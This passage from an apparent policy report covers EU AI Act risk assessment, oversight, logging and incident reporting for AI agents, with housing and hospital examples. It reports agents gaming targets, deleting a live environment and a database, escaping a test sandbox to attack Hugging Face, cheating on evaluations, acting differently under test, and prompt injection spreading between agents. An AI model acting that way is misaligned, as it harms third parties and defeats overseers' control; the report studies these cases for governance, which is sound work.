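The office can also compare the agent with its own staff, who handled the same applications last year. Suppose the staff closed 900 files and an audit finds the same 3% error rate, or 27 wrongful closures. The agent is as accurate per file, but it makes twice as many errors because it closes twice as many files. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the agent "matches human accuracy" without mentioning the additional errors.

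Most of the 900 extra closures are not errors under the officials' definition, because a required document was missing and the deadline had passed. The estimate of 54 therefore leaves them out. Last year, staff would have phoned the applicant, or waited another week because the certificate was on its way from abroad. The agent followed the written rules and met its target in a way the office would not have accepted, as the developer's pathway describes.

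The office has to decide whether it wants the old leniency. It might conclude that staff had been too generous to some applicants and that strict deadlines are fairer to those who met them. If it does want the leniency, it should make it a written rule, for example that someone must try to phone the applicant before a file is closed. Changing the target to count applications decided would also help, because closing a file would no longer count towards it.

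The trial also doesn't measure how applicants would reply to the agent's letters, because last year's applicants were replying to letters from staff. If the agent's requests are less clear, more papers will be late and the real number of closures will be higher than in the trial.

### What an official's review changes

The obvious safeguard is to have an official approve each closure. This adds another probability to the formula for expected harm, the chance that the official misses a wrongful closure. The office can measure this chance by taking 30 complete applications, moving one paper in each to the wrong folder, and mixing them into the closures that officials review.

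In one version of the test, officials see only the agent's summary, such as "proof of income missing after two reminders", and stop 6 of the 30. In the other, they open the original documents and stop 20.

| Arrangement | Wrongful closures that get through | Expected a year | Range from the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closes files by itself | All | 54 | 25 to 115 |
| An official approves them from the agent's summary | 4 in 5 | 43 | 20 to 92 |
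| An official opens the documents each time | 1 in 3 | 18 | 8 to 38 |

The ranges in the last column are too narrow because we calculated them as if the officials' results were exact. With only 30 test files, if the measured catch rate is two thirds, the true rate could be anywhere from about a half to four fifths. The difference between the two kinds of review is still large enough to act on.

It fits a pattern in the scenarios of La Malfa and colleagues, who attribute many errors to the interaction between agent and worker. In these cases, the agent's answer is consistent with its inputs but wrong for the situation, and the worker acts on it because it sounds confident. An official who reads only the summary has the same inputs as the agent and little reason to disagree.

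If opening the documents takes ten minutes a file, 1,800 closures a year take 300 hours. That is manageable if they arrive at seven or eight a day. But if the agent proposes 400 closures on the last day of the month and an official has two hours for them, each file gets 18 seconds, and the result will probably be closer to the second row than the third. The office could limit how many closures the agent may propose in a day.

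Review also lets officials use their judgement again on closures that break no rule. The test did not measure this because all 30 files were complete.

### The entries for the Article 27 assessment

The city is a public body, so it must complete the fundamental rights impact assessment once the duties for high-risk systems apply to it. The assessment's six elements are those in RGPD's text of Article 27. The entries assume the office has chosen full review.

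| Element | The housing office's entry | Scenario fields used |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Process | The agent checks applications for housing assistance against registers, requests papers, proposes closures and drafts decisions. An official approves every closure and decision | Agent action |
| (b) Period and frequency | Every working day for two years; about 12,000 applications a year | None |
| (c) People affected | Applicants whose papers are late or in another language; applicants with no registered address; their families | Affected people |
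| (d) Specific risks | To reduce the backlog, the agent proposes to close files that are complete or still within the deadline, and the applicant loses her place. Expected cases after review: 18 a year, and 54 if review fails | Trigger, agent action, harm |
| (e) Human oversight | An official opens the original documents before approving a closure, with ten minutes for each file and authority to refuse | Existing check |
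| (f) If the risk materialises | The head of intake reopens the file with its original date within five working days. Applicants can complain in person, by telephone or through an interpreter | Harm |

Two fields of the scenario, the permission and the sign, match none of the elements, so the office should attach the full scenario.

The original scenario did not include the applicants in element (c) who have no registered address. The office could have learned about them from a local group, as ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a course for civil society organisations, suggests. The course says migrant organisations can point out problems in welfare systems such as language barriers, mismatched documents and informal housing. A family that sublets a room without a contract may not appear in the population register at that address. The agent would ask for a tenancy agreement,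 the family would have none to send, and the file would close. The audit would record the closure as correct, so the office needs a separate scenario for this case.

ECNL also lists signs of a weak assessment, including reliance on the provider's assurances alone and generic measures such as training. An entry for element (e) such as "staff receive training and the supplier has tested the agent" would show both. A strong assessment considers less intrusive options, including no AI at all. Here the realistic alternative is an agent that reads applications, checks registers and requests papers but cannot propose closures. This would keep most of the time savings. Whether it would be better than full review depends on how many files would then stay open indefinitely, which the office could test in another trial.

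According to ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, the assessment must inform the decision to deploy a system, not merely justify it afterwards. The housing office therefore has to agree before the trial on what result would stop the project.

### What has no match on the other list

The closure scenario descends neatly from a developer's pathway, but the two lists of risks do not match line by line.

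| Risk | Model developer | Housing office |
|---|---|---|
| The model helps somebody build a biological or chemical weapon | One of the four specified systemic risks, so signatories to the Code must assess it | No counterpart |
| The agent reaches its target by means its user would not accept | Related to loss of control, another specified risk | The agent closes files to clear a backlog |
| The agent treats city districts unequally | Not among the four specified risks | Needs a scenario of its own |

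The weapons pathway may rightly take up much of the developer's analysis, but the housing office has nothing to add to it. The agent handles application forms and registers, so a paragraph about pathogens in the office's assessment would only distract from the applicants.

Even the match in the middle row is loose, because the housing office can switch its agent off at any time. The same tendency underlies loss of control and the wrongful closures, but a developer that tested only for resistance to shutdown could miss the form it takes here.

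A developer could still analyze unequal treatment of districts under the Code's open-ended track, but a problem confined to one city would hardly count as a systemic risk. A model's general difficulty with unusual documents might count as one if hundreds of public authorities used agents built on that model.

The office can look for the problem in its own trial. Suppose 2,000 of the applications came from the harbour district, where many people sublet, and the agent closed 500 of them, or 25%. From the rest of the city it closed 1,300 out of 10,000, or 13%. If 3% of closures in each area are wrong, there are 15 wrongful closures in the harbour district and 39 elsewhere. Although the error rate per closure is the same, an applicant from the harbour district is almost twice as likely to lose her place by mistake (0.75% against 0.39%). She is also almost twice as likely to lose it under the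 rules, perhaps because they require a document that her landlord refuses to give her. The office has to count closures by district to see this, because each closure may be correct when reviewed on its own.

The office can make that count using the addresses it already has. To find out whether the difference follows ethnic origin, it might need to use the exception for sensitive data, but the European Parliament and Council stated that this exception creates no obligation to look for bias. If the office leaves this question out of its assessment, none of the six elements will clearly require the office to ask it later.

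## Risks that fall between developer, system provider and deployer

The housing office could trace its closure scenario to a tendency the model's developer had seen in tests. Other harms have no such starting point. They can come from combining parts made by different companies, from contact with another organisation's agent, or from tasks nobody had in mind when they approved the agent.

### Harms that arise only in combination

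Suppose the hospital's recruitment agent sends interview invitations through a calendar service run by a fourth company. The service marks an invitation as "declined" if nobody answers within twelve hours. The model interprets "declined" as a refusal, as most people would, and the recruitment firm has instructed the agent to close the applications of people who decline. A nurse who works a twelve-hour night shift and then goes to sleep wakes up to find the application closed, even though every part worked as its maker intended.

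| Part of the problem | Who can see it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The service marks unanswered invitations as "declined" | Calendar company; recruitment firm, if it reads the manual | Calendar company |
| The model takes the label at face value | Model developer and recruitment firm, if they test for it | Model developer and recruitment firm |
| The agent closes applications after a refusal | Recruitment firm and hospital | Recruitment firm; hospital, if the product has a setting for it |
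| Nurses on night shifts answer late | Hospital | Nobody, but the hospital can allow more time |

Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many-hands problem". Different parties hold responsibility, control and knowledge, and none sees the whole risk. They consider toolmakers the hardest case. A company that only supplies a calendar service, for example, provides neither a general-purpose model nor an AI system, so it has none of the Act's main roles. The Act applies to it mostly through its contract with the provider of a high-risk system.

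The model developer's duties depend on what it can foresee. In *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*, Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) ask the AI Office to explain what a developer must do about "foreseeable" integration of its model into agents. A developer can foresee that agents will use calendars, but it could hardly foresee one service's twelve-hour rule. It could still test for a more general weakness, such as the model failing to question an ambiguous label from a tool before taking a step that is hard to reverse. It seems reasonable to limit the developer's duty to such general weaknesses, but no official guidance sets that limit.

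The recruitment firm's duties are also limited, because Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this may leave out harms from behaviour that emerges in use and that the provider did not anticipate. The limit would not excuse the firm in the calendar example, because the firm could solve the problem with one instruction to ask a recruiter before closing an application, although somebody would have to discover the problem first.

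### Whether cooperation and testing can close the gap

Defenders of the Act can reply that it already gives the parties what they need. Providers of high-risk systems must take the model's known limitations into account and have written agreements with their suppliers. AAIF adds that companies building agents need enough information from model and tool providers to test the full system.

Testing in context is more practical than testing every configuration in advance. A firm that offers three models and ten optional tools has 3 × 2<sup>10</sup> = 3,072 possible configurations, before it considers any customer's working hours. It can't test them all thoroughly, but the hospital uses only one. If the hospital ran fifty old applications through that configuration, with the nurses' replies arriving at their original times, it would probably find the calendar problem in an afternoon.

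Contracts are a less certain remedy. The AI Office has still not published the voluntary model terms that the Act provides for, according to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026). As substitutes, the paper points to model clauses for public procurement, drafted with the Commission's support, and sample clauses from the Society for Computers & Law. It also argues that model developers should state whether, and under what conditions, their models suit high-risk uses. The hospital could ask for that statement without waiting for the AI Office.

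An agreement covers only the companies that sign it. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) notes that supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the roles in the Act suggest. A month after the hospital's test, for example, the calendar company might shorten its limit from twelve hours to six. The agreement should therefore require notice of such changes, and the hospital should repeat the relevant tests when it receives notice.

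Gardhouse and colleagues also object that a deployer may be responsible for supervising an agent without having the technical means to monitor or override it, a problem that a written promise to cooperate does not solve. They are concerned, too, that the Act requires relatively little of deployers on performance, although deployers choose the tools, permissions and setting. In a purchase contract, a test copy of the system and a working control for stopping it would help the hospital more than another general promise to cooperate.

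### What product teams notice and act on

The reply also depends on somebody looking for these problems. *The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 people who build agents for users, each from a different product team at IBM. Because they work on products, their position is closer to the recruitment firm's than to the model developer's.

Before the interview, each builder filled in a questionnaire about their product and the risks relevant to it. In the interview, which lasted about an hour, builders discussed recent conversations about risk in their teams, ranked five risks they had rated as relevant, and drew a *bow-tie diagram* of one risk they had tried to reduce. This diagram has the unwanted event in the middle, its causes and the measures against them on one side, and its consequences and the measures against those on the other. The table shows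 the risks that came up most often.

| Risk | Builders who raised it, out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate results, with errors building up over several steps | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of company or personal information | 14 |
| Attacks on connected tools and data, or damage to them | 10 |
| An agent breaking the rules set for it | 8 |
| Behaviour that is hard to reproduce | 8 |
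| Unclear accountability for an agent's actions | 8 |

Most of these risks could make the product fail or put customers off. Builders paid less attention to wider effects such as job losses. To explain why they ranked a risk highly, 14 builders mentioned the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would use it, 12 failures after launch, 11 legal compliance and 9 business goals. One builder prioritized leaks of personal data because clients were always concerned about them.

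The hospital is the recruitment firm's customer, but the nurse is not, so her lost interview may matter to the firm only if the hospital or the law makes it matter. Eleven builders mentioned compliance, which suggests that legal duties have some effect. The hospital could add to that effect by requiring the product to pass a test of its early rejections before the hospital pays for it.

Fifteen builders described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to lie outside their own job. One, who identified as "the tech guy", handled reproducibility as far as possible and called regulatory issues "not really my concern". One team had to work around a security flaw in a tool it depended on because the tool's owners did not consider the flaw a priority. Builders also disagreed about users' responsibility. One would blame the office worker if the tool worked badly,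 while another wanted to separate the agent's failures from the worker's so that nobody lost a job over them.

All this happened inside one company, where a manager could in principle settle the dispute. The problem is probably worse between the recruitment firm, the calendar company and the model developer, because they have no common manager.

The study is limited to one company and relies on what people reported about their own work. Lee and colleagues recruited builders who had already dealt with risks, so other teams may notice fewer of them. The numbers are counts of builders who brought up a subject in conversation, so the 27 who did not mention unclear accountability may still have had that problem.

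### Responsibility inside the developer's company

The Code of Practice covers responsibility for risk only within the model developer. Commitment 8 requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). These are overseeing the company's risk management, owning and managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The developer must describe this allocation in its safety framework, give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

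Clear ownership would help with the kind of dispute between teams that Lee and colleagues found, at least for systemic risks. But it does not determine whether the developer, the recruitment firm or the hospital should deal with a misread calendar label. The developer's risk owner can meet every duty under Commitment 8 without knowing about the hospital.

The hospital and the recruitment firm could use the same idea in their own contract by naming, for each serious scenario, one person who must act when the warning sign appears, even if another company's component is the cause. That person might only be able to switch off automatic closures and call the supplier, but this would be enough to protect the next applicant while the companies argue about the cause.

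### When agents from different organisations meet

Testing a configuration is much harder when part of it belongs to somebody else. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues at the Gradient Institute (2026), sorts interactions between agents into three tiers by the minimum governance the agents have in common. The institute prepared the framework for the Australian government. The table applies the three tiers to the hospital.

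| Tier | Example | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | The hospital's ranking agent passes a shortlist to its booking agent | The hospital, with its supplier |
| Several organisations accept shared rules | The hospital's agent books temporary nurses from a staffing agency's agent | Each organisation for its own agent; the contract or platform for what passes between them |
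| No shared rules exist | Applicants' personal agents answer invitations | The hospital for its own agent; anything more needs collective action |

An organisation can easily put itself in the wrong row. Reid and colleagues warn that a system built for human customers or suppliers changes tier as soon as one of them sends an agent. Suppose a hospital invites 100 nurses to choose from 40 interview slots, first come, first served. If 45 of the nurses have personal agents that reply within a minute, those agents will take every slot before most of the other nurses have read the message. No agent has malfunctioned, and a test with human applicants would not have revealed the problem. The hospital can prevent this on its own by collecting replies for two days and then allocating the slots regardless of who replied first.

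Agents can misunderstand each other even when they follow agreed rules. The staffing agency's agent might list a nurse as "available" because she has no other booking, while the hospital's agent takes this to mean that she has agreed to work, leaving the ward one nurse short that night. A fixed message format helps when information is missing, but here the field is filled in and each agent uses it correctly by its own definition. Reid and colleagues recommend that the organisations agree on what important terms mean, and that both agents restate a deal before committing to it.

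Mistakes are also harder to undo when they involve another organisation. In one of their examples, a company mistakenly lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company cannot simply cancel the order, because it now has an agreement with the seller. The agent should check its authority again immediately before committing, and a cooling-off period would give a person time to notice the error.

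Prompt injection can also spread across these boundaries when an agent obeys a hidden command and passes it to the next agent. Reid and colleagues cite researchers who found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant such commands on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The hospital can reduce this risk by having an agent with no permission to act rephrase incoming text before the recruitment agent receives it.

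Price collusion is a different kind of problem because the organisations that run the agents may benefit from it. Pricing agents can learn that undercutting a rival leads only to another price cut, while rivals often follow an increase. Reid and colleagues point to German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. If staffing agencies' agents did the same with nurses' hourly rates, each agent could pass its own company's tests, and the agencies would have little reason to investigate. A shared booking platform could compare price movements across agencies, but without one the problem falls to competition authorities.

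The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. The petrol stations did not use language models, and much of the research on language-model agents comes from simulations. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* cites an experiment in which two models together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, against less than 3% for either model alone. The experiment examined how an adversary could deliberately misuse a combination of safe models, so the figure is weaker evidence about accidents than it seems. In industry consultations, Reid and colleagues found that organisations have so far rarely connected agents on purpose. Personal agents may therefore reach the hospital before it has connected any agents of its own.

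### What EU rules leave open between organisations

Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Canadian AI institute Mila who also works at Microsoft AI, examined how the AI Act applies to these interactions. Article 72(2) requires providers of high-risk systems, where relevant, to analyse how their systems interact with other AI systems after release. But each provider analyses only what it can observe, and the Act has no mechanism for combining the findings.

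The rules for testing before release have a similar gap. A provider must consider reasonably foreseeable risks, but it cannot test its agent against every other agent that it might interact with. Under the Code, model developers should consider tendencies such as collusion, but a test of one model will not show what happens when it interacts with another. According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, the Code does not make clear whether model developers have any responsibility for harm that arises only from interactions between agents.

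The Commission's plan to assess linked agents together applies only when they serve one high-risk purpose. Nugteren points out that this leaves out separately controlled agents that share no such purpose. The nurses' personal agents exist to help their owners, and none was built to select staff. The nurses probably have no duties as deployers either, because their use is personal.

Deployers also lack a standard way to tell a supplier what they need from an agent that will deal with others. The hospital could write its own requirements, such as a limit on how many messages the agent exchanges with one applicant before a recruiter takes over. It would then need the supplier's help to check that the limit works.

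Nugteren proposes dividing the work according to what each party can see. Model developers would document what they know about their models' behaviour with other agents and state where they have not tested it. System providers and deployers would be mainly responsible for testing in their own settings. They would test how the agent behaves under competition, under conflicting instructions, and with systems that have different goals, but would not need to try every possible partner.

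This is a sensible division, and the hospital could start on its part without new law. It could simulate four applicants: one that answers instantly, one that keeps asking for exceptions, one that contradicts itself and one that sends hidden instructions. Reid and colleagues accept simulations as a fallback but prefer joint tests with the other organisations' real agents, because a simulation depends on guesses about how those agents work. A joint test with the staffing agency is realistic because the hospital can require it in the contract, but the hospital can only simulate applicants' agents.

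The proposal works less well for harms that no participant can see, such as a gradual rise in prices across a market. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already collect under the Act. It could then notice patterns that individual companies miss, but only if the companies record their interactions in comparable ways. Nugteren recommends piloting such methods before turning them into standards.

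### An agent whose tasks nobody can list

A general office agent is hard to approve even if it never interacts with another agent, because the usual procedure requires a list of everything a new system will do. Reid and colleagues explain that such a list is impossible for an agent meant to handle whatever its users ask. Many agents never get beyond experiments because assessors will not approve behaviour that they cannot describe or guarantee. The report gives no figures for how often this happens.

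Builders usually gain approval by restricting the agent until it fits the old procedure. In the study of IBM's product teams, for example, 15 of the 35 builders limited how far their agent could adapt, using measures such as fixed steps or response formats. Eight restricted its tools or how it used them, seven required people to confirm or revise its actions, and five gave it easier goals. One team ended up with a "predefined workflow" instead of a fully adaptable agent. Twelve builders said that measures against risk could reduce performance, and one complained that the more they limited the tools, the less valuable the product became.

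For decisions about people, the restriction is usually worth the inconvenience. A hospital that allows its agent only to rank applicants and book interviews loses some convenience, but applicants would bear most of the risk if the agent could do anything that might fill a vacancy. For a task with fixed steps, a conventional program may even be enough.

The argument is weaker for a general assistant that helps an office manager with travel, room bookings and reports. Restricting it to three approved tasks would remove most of the reason for having it. Refusing it may also encourage staff to use agents that the hospital does not know about, which would leave the hospital with less control. Reid and colleagues raise two possible alternatives but do not claim that either has been shown to work.

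### Approving plans

Alternatively, a person can approve the agent's plan each time. Suppose a manager asks the agent to prepare for Friday's interviews. It proposes to read the list of applicants, book two rooms, email the interviewers and withdraw the invitations of anyone who has not replied. The manager can cross out the last step before anything happens. She has to judge only this sequence of actions, not every sequence the agent could choose.

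The plan may have to change once the work begins. If a room is already taken, for example, approving the whole plan again just to switch rooms would be tiresome. The hospital could let the agent make small changes but require new approval before it uses a tool or contacts a person not listed in the plan.

An approved plan is also useful only if the agent follows it. Reid and colleagues describe a technique for protecting private data in which an agent writes its plan as a small program, and separate software runs the program and blocks data from going where it should not. The hospital could use the same arrangement to block any step the manager had not approved. This is safer than trusting the agent's description of what it will do, because a model's stated reasoning does not always match its actions.

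As with approving rejections or closures, the method's greatest weakness is the time it takes the reviewer. Reviewing sixty plans a day at five minutes each takes five hours. The method therefore suits unusual tasks with serious consequences better than the routine work most organisations want an agent to do.

### Building up evidence as with an apprentice

The second alternative is to give the agent more freedom as it proves reliable. It might begin by drafting emails for a person to send, then send internal emails itself, and later email people outside the hospital. The assessor would approve each extension based on recorded results, and would not need to predict every future task at the start.

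The record has to be longer than people might expect. If an agent makes no serious mistake in *n* similar, independent tasks, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its error rate is about 3/*n*, by a common rule. After 300 tasks without a serious mistake, the rate could still be as high as 1%, or up to 120 serious mistakes a year at 12,000 tasks a year. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the hospital would need about 3,000 tasks without a serious mistake.

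An agent has one advantage over a human apprentice here, because the hospital can run it on thousands of old cases in a copy of its systems within days. But the comparison with an apprentice fails in other ways:

- A new model version may behave differently, so part of the record no longer applies after an update.
- Good results with room bookings say little about how the agent will handle a complaint.
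- Copies of one agent share its flaws, so a single weakness can affect every department on the same day.
- Some models behave differently when they appear to detect a test, as research that Gardhouse and colleagues cite suggests.

The hospital can allow for some of this by keeping a separate record for each kind of task and returning to closer supervision after the model changes. Occasional unannounced checks of real work would also help with the last problem.

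Neither alternative replaces the duties that apply before a high-risk system's first use. The hospital could use tests on old applications to support its assessment, and later use its record of the agent's supervised work to decide whether a recruiter still needs to check every interview booking. But it could not let the agent learn which nurses to reject by rejecting real applicants, and then present the results as the assessment.

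Reid and colleagues also point out that nobody can punish an AI system or make it answer for its actions. An apprentice given more responsibility takes on some of the accountability, but an agent cannot. The hospital should therefore record, each time it extends the agent's permissions, which manager approved the change, what evidence that manager had, and who can withdraw the permission the same day.

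## How incidents and logs correct the scenarios after deployment

A manager can withdraw an agent's permission the same day only if she learns that something has gone wrong. She may learn this from the records of the agent's work, a complaint, or an incident at another organisation. If somebody also passes the information to those who wrote the scenarios and to the developer, the hospital and the recruitment firm can correct the scenarios they wrote before the agent started work, and the developer can correct the pathway behind them.

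### What a record of a run must contain

Suppose a nurse complains in June that the agent wrongly rejected her in March. Running her application through the agent again may not explain what happened, because the same input can lead to different tool calls and results. The hospital needs a record of the original run, which *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls a *trajectory*. For each step, it contains the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what it observed afterwards.

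Those four items describe the agent's behaviour, but to reconstruct the nurse's case, the hospital would also need the model version, the settings and the approvals.

| What to record | What it would settle in the nurse's case |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Whether the supplier had changed the model since the hospital's tests |
| Instructions, permissions and stored memory at the time | Whether the one-hour deadline applied, and whether the agent could reject her by itself |
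| Each tool call, with its exact content and time | When the agent sent the rejection, and whether her shift had ended |
| What each tool returned | Whether the calendar had marked her invitation as "declined" |
| Each approval, with the reviewer's name and what they had on screen | Whether a recruiter opened her messages or read only a summary |
| The final state of the applicant database | Whether her application is closed, whatever the agent reported |

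Finding the cause in such a record can be slow. According to Huo and colleagues, agents that fix software problems often take more than 40 steps, and a bad decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50. Even the best models are only modestly accurate at identifying the step where a run went wrong. A person can save time by working backwards from the harm, first to the rejection email and then to whatever the agent had last read about the nurse. The agent's written reasoning may help locate the cause, but the tool calls are better evidence because they record what it did.

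Huo and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, regular samples for experts to read, and a way for users to report unexpected behaviour. But at the hospital the users are recruiters, and the nurse never uses the agent. The hospital should therefore give every rejection email a reference number that applicants can quote when they complain, so that staff could find the right run in minutes.

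The checklist is sensible, but the paper doesn't test whether organisations that follow it have fewer failures. "Risk-free" is also an overstatement, because even a perfect log can only record the first wrongful rejection after it happens.

### When the agent changes after release

Behavioural drift can come from new memory, tools, data or model versions, and organisations sometimes cause it deliberately. Huo and colleagues suggest extracting lessons from past runs and adding them to the agent's instructions, memory or tools. This could reduce errors, but the lessons might be wrong. If busy recruiters approve nearly every rejection of a candidate who replies late, an agent that learns from their approvals might start proposing such rejections sooner. Huo and colleagues ask who audits a change that an agent makes to itself, but do not answer the question.

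Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a *substantial modification* needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

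Nannini and colleagues apply this test to three kinds of change. The examples below adapt them to the hospital.

| Kind of change | Example | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipated adaptation | The agent chooses between two documented ways of sending a reminder | No, if the provider foresaw, tested, documented and assessed it |
| Continued learning | The firm retrains the model on the hospital's past decisions | Possibly, if the conformity assessment did not anticipate it |
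| Emergent drift | After months of stored cases, the agent starts to treat slow replies as a lack of interest | Hardest to judge, because the provider may not notice it |

They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace its drift. A conformity assessment covers a certain range of behaviour. If the agent can leave that range undetected, the provider can no longer demonstrate that the system complies. They therefore recommend a limited list of tools, memory that the provider can replay, and automatic comparison of the agent's behaviour with its behaviour in the original assessment.

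A provider could argue that the Act does not require it to explain every change. The legal definition of an AI system expressly allows for adaptation after deployment, and a planned change is not a substantial modification. The recruitment firm could keep the same model version, clear the agent's memory after each vacancy and require a recruiter to approve every rejection. These limits would let it foresee the range of possible actions without predicting each one. It could also detect drift from results alone, before knowing the cause.

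For example, the hospital could keep 200 old applications as a fixed test and run them through a copy of the agent every month. Suppose the agent proposes 12 rejections in January and 24 in June, having added 14 applicants to the January list and dropped 2. Some answers will change by chance, but chance should add about as many applicants to the list as it removes. A split at least as uneven as 14 to 2 would occur by chance only about 4 times in 1,000, so the hospital would have good reason to stop the agent and read the run records.

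This reply works for an agent with a narrow job, largely because the firm has by then made the drift detectable. It doesn't work for a general assistant that finds its own tools and carries memories between tasks, since no fixed set of cases represents its work. Nannini and colleagues' conclusion is an interpretation of the law, and authorities will not have to apply the high-risk requirements to recruitment agents until December 2027. The conclusion is still a good design rule for agents that make or prepare decisions about people.

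### Who reports a serious incident, and to whom

The Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. An organisation's duties to report serious incidents depend on its role.

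| Who reports | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer of a high-risk system | The provider first, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | Immediately |
| Provider of a high-risk system | The market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Within 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
| Provider of a high-risk system that also developed its model | The AI Office, with some exceptions | The same deadlines |
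| Developer of a model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |

The provider's deadlines, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, are outer limits that run from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A provider may send an incomplete report first. For model developers, the Code of Practice adds deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The European Commission has also published a template for developers' reports, which states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

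A report from the hospital could reach the AI Office without reaching the model's developer. The hospital tells the recruitment firm, the firm tells the national authority, and the authority must immediately notify the Commission, which includes the AI Office. Article 73 does not require any of them to tell the developer. If the authority cannot finish its investigation without information about the model, it can ask the AI Office to obtain it and should receive whatever is relevant within 30 days. That procedure is for getting information from the developer, though the questions may alert the developer to the problem.

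The developer can learn of incidents more directly if the firm's contract provides for it. The Code also expects signatories to consider how to make it easier for system providers and users to report incidents to them. Once a signatory knows about an incident, it must take the incident into account when it next looks for systemic risks. If the developer supplies the agent itself, the deployer must inform it directly, because it is the provider.

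Most of the hospital's errors would never enter this system. A discriminatory rejection might breach obligations that protect fundamental rights, but a careless deadline that makes a nurse miss an interview may not. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) describes the draft guidance on Article 73 that the Commission issued in September 2025. Whatever the final threshold, the hospital and the firm should agree to exchange lists of smaller errors every few months, and the firm should pass on any that seem to come from the model.

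Fixing a system after an incident can destroy evidence of what went wrong. Under Article 73, a provider must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The hospital can apply the same rule to minor incidents by switching off automatic actions and copying the records before the firm installs a fix.

### Amazon's coding agent and the deleted environment

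According to Gardhouse and Oueslati, Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage at the company's cloud business. Amazon gave a different account in February 2026, after the *Financial Times* had reported the event. It blamed a user's misconfigured access controls and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also said the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one region.

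The size of the outage is in dispute, but both explanations of its cause can be right. One describes the agent's action and the other the permission that made it possible, and a scenario needs both. Amazon's comparison with other tools is fair as far as the permission goes, but the same excessive permission is more dangerous when an agent has it. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if somebody has written that step, whereas an agent can choose deletion as a way to solve a problem.

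The general pathway, in which an agent with broad access takes an irreversible step before anyone stops it, was already known. Replit's coding agent had deleted a real database earlier in 2025. Whatever scenarios Amazon had written, its controls did not cover the more specific case in which an engineer asks the agent to work on a live system, the agent has broader access than intended, and no second person has to approve the deletion.

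The list of the agent's actions and permissions should change to include rights that the agent inherits from the person using it, because a list of the agent's own tools could omit them. The entry for the existing check should also change. Amazon announced that it had made a colleague's review mandatory for access to production systems. The developer's pathway can stay as it is.

Amazon both supplied and used the agent, so poor communication between a provider and its customer cannot explain the failure. The AI Act probably would not have required a report either. Writing software is not in itself a high-risk use, and Amazon restored the service, so any disruption was reversible. Other companies with similar agents learned about the danger from a newspaper two months later.

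### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the agents to an environment without internet access. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, apparently without being told to. The independent evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test, whereas early accounts had described an attempt to steal the answers.

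This pathway was known too. An agent reaches its target by means its user would not accept, as in the housing office's wrongful closures. METR had reported a few months earlier that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. But the safeguards had not covered the specific scenario in which agents left a test with their filters off and harmed a company that had no part in it.

OpenAI's risk assessment for its own testing should therefore change, along with every conclusion that depends on the assumption that the agents have no internet access. Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook gives almost the same assumption as an example of what an assessor should write down. With such a record, a developer could quickly find the affected conclusions. The hospital has no reason to add a paragraph about cyberattacks to its fundamental rights assessment, but if its record relies on the agent being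 unable to reach outside systems, somebody should test whether it can.

It is less clear whether OpenAI had to report the incident in the EU. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules, which in any case apply to providers of models already on the market. The Next Web notes that OpenAI attributed the breach mainly to a research model it had never released.

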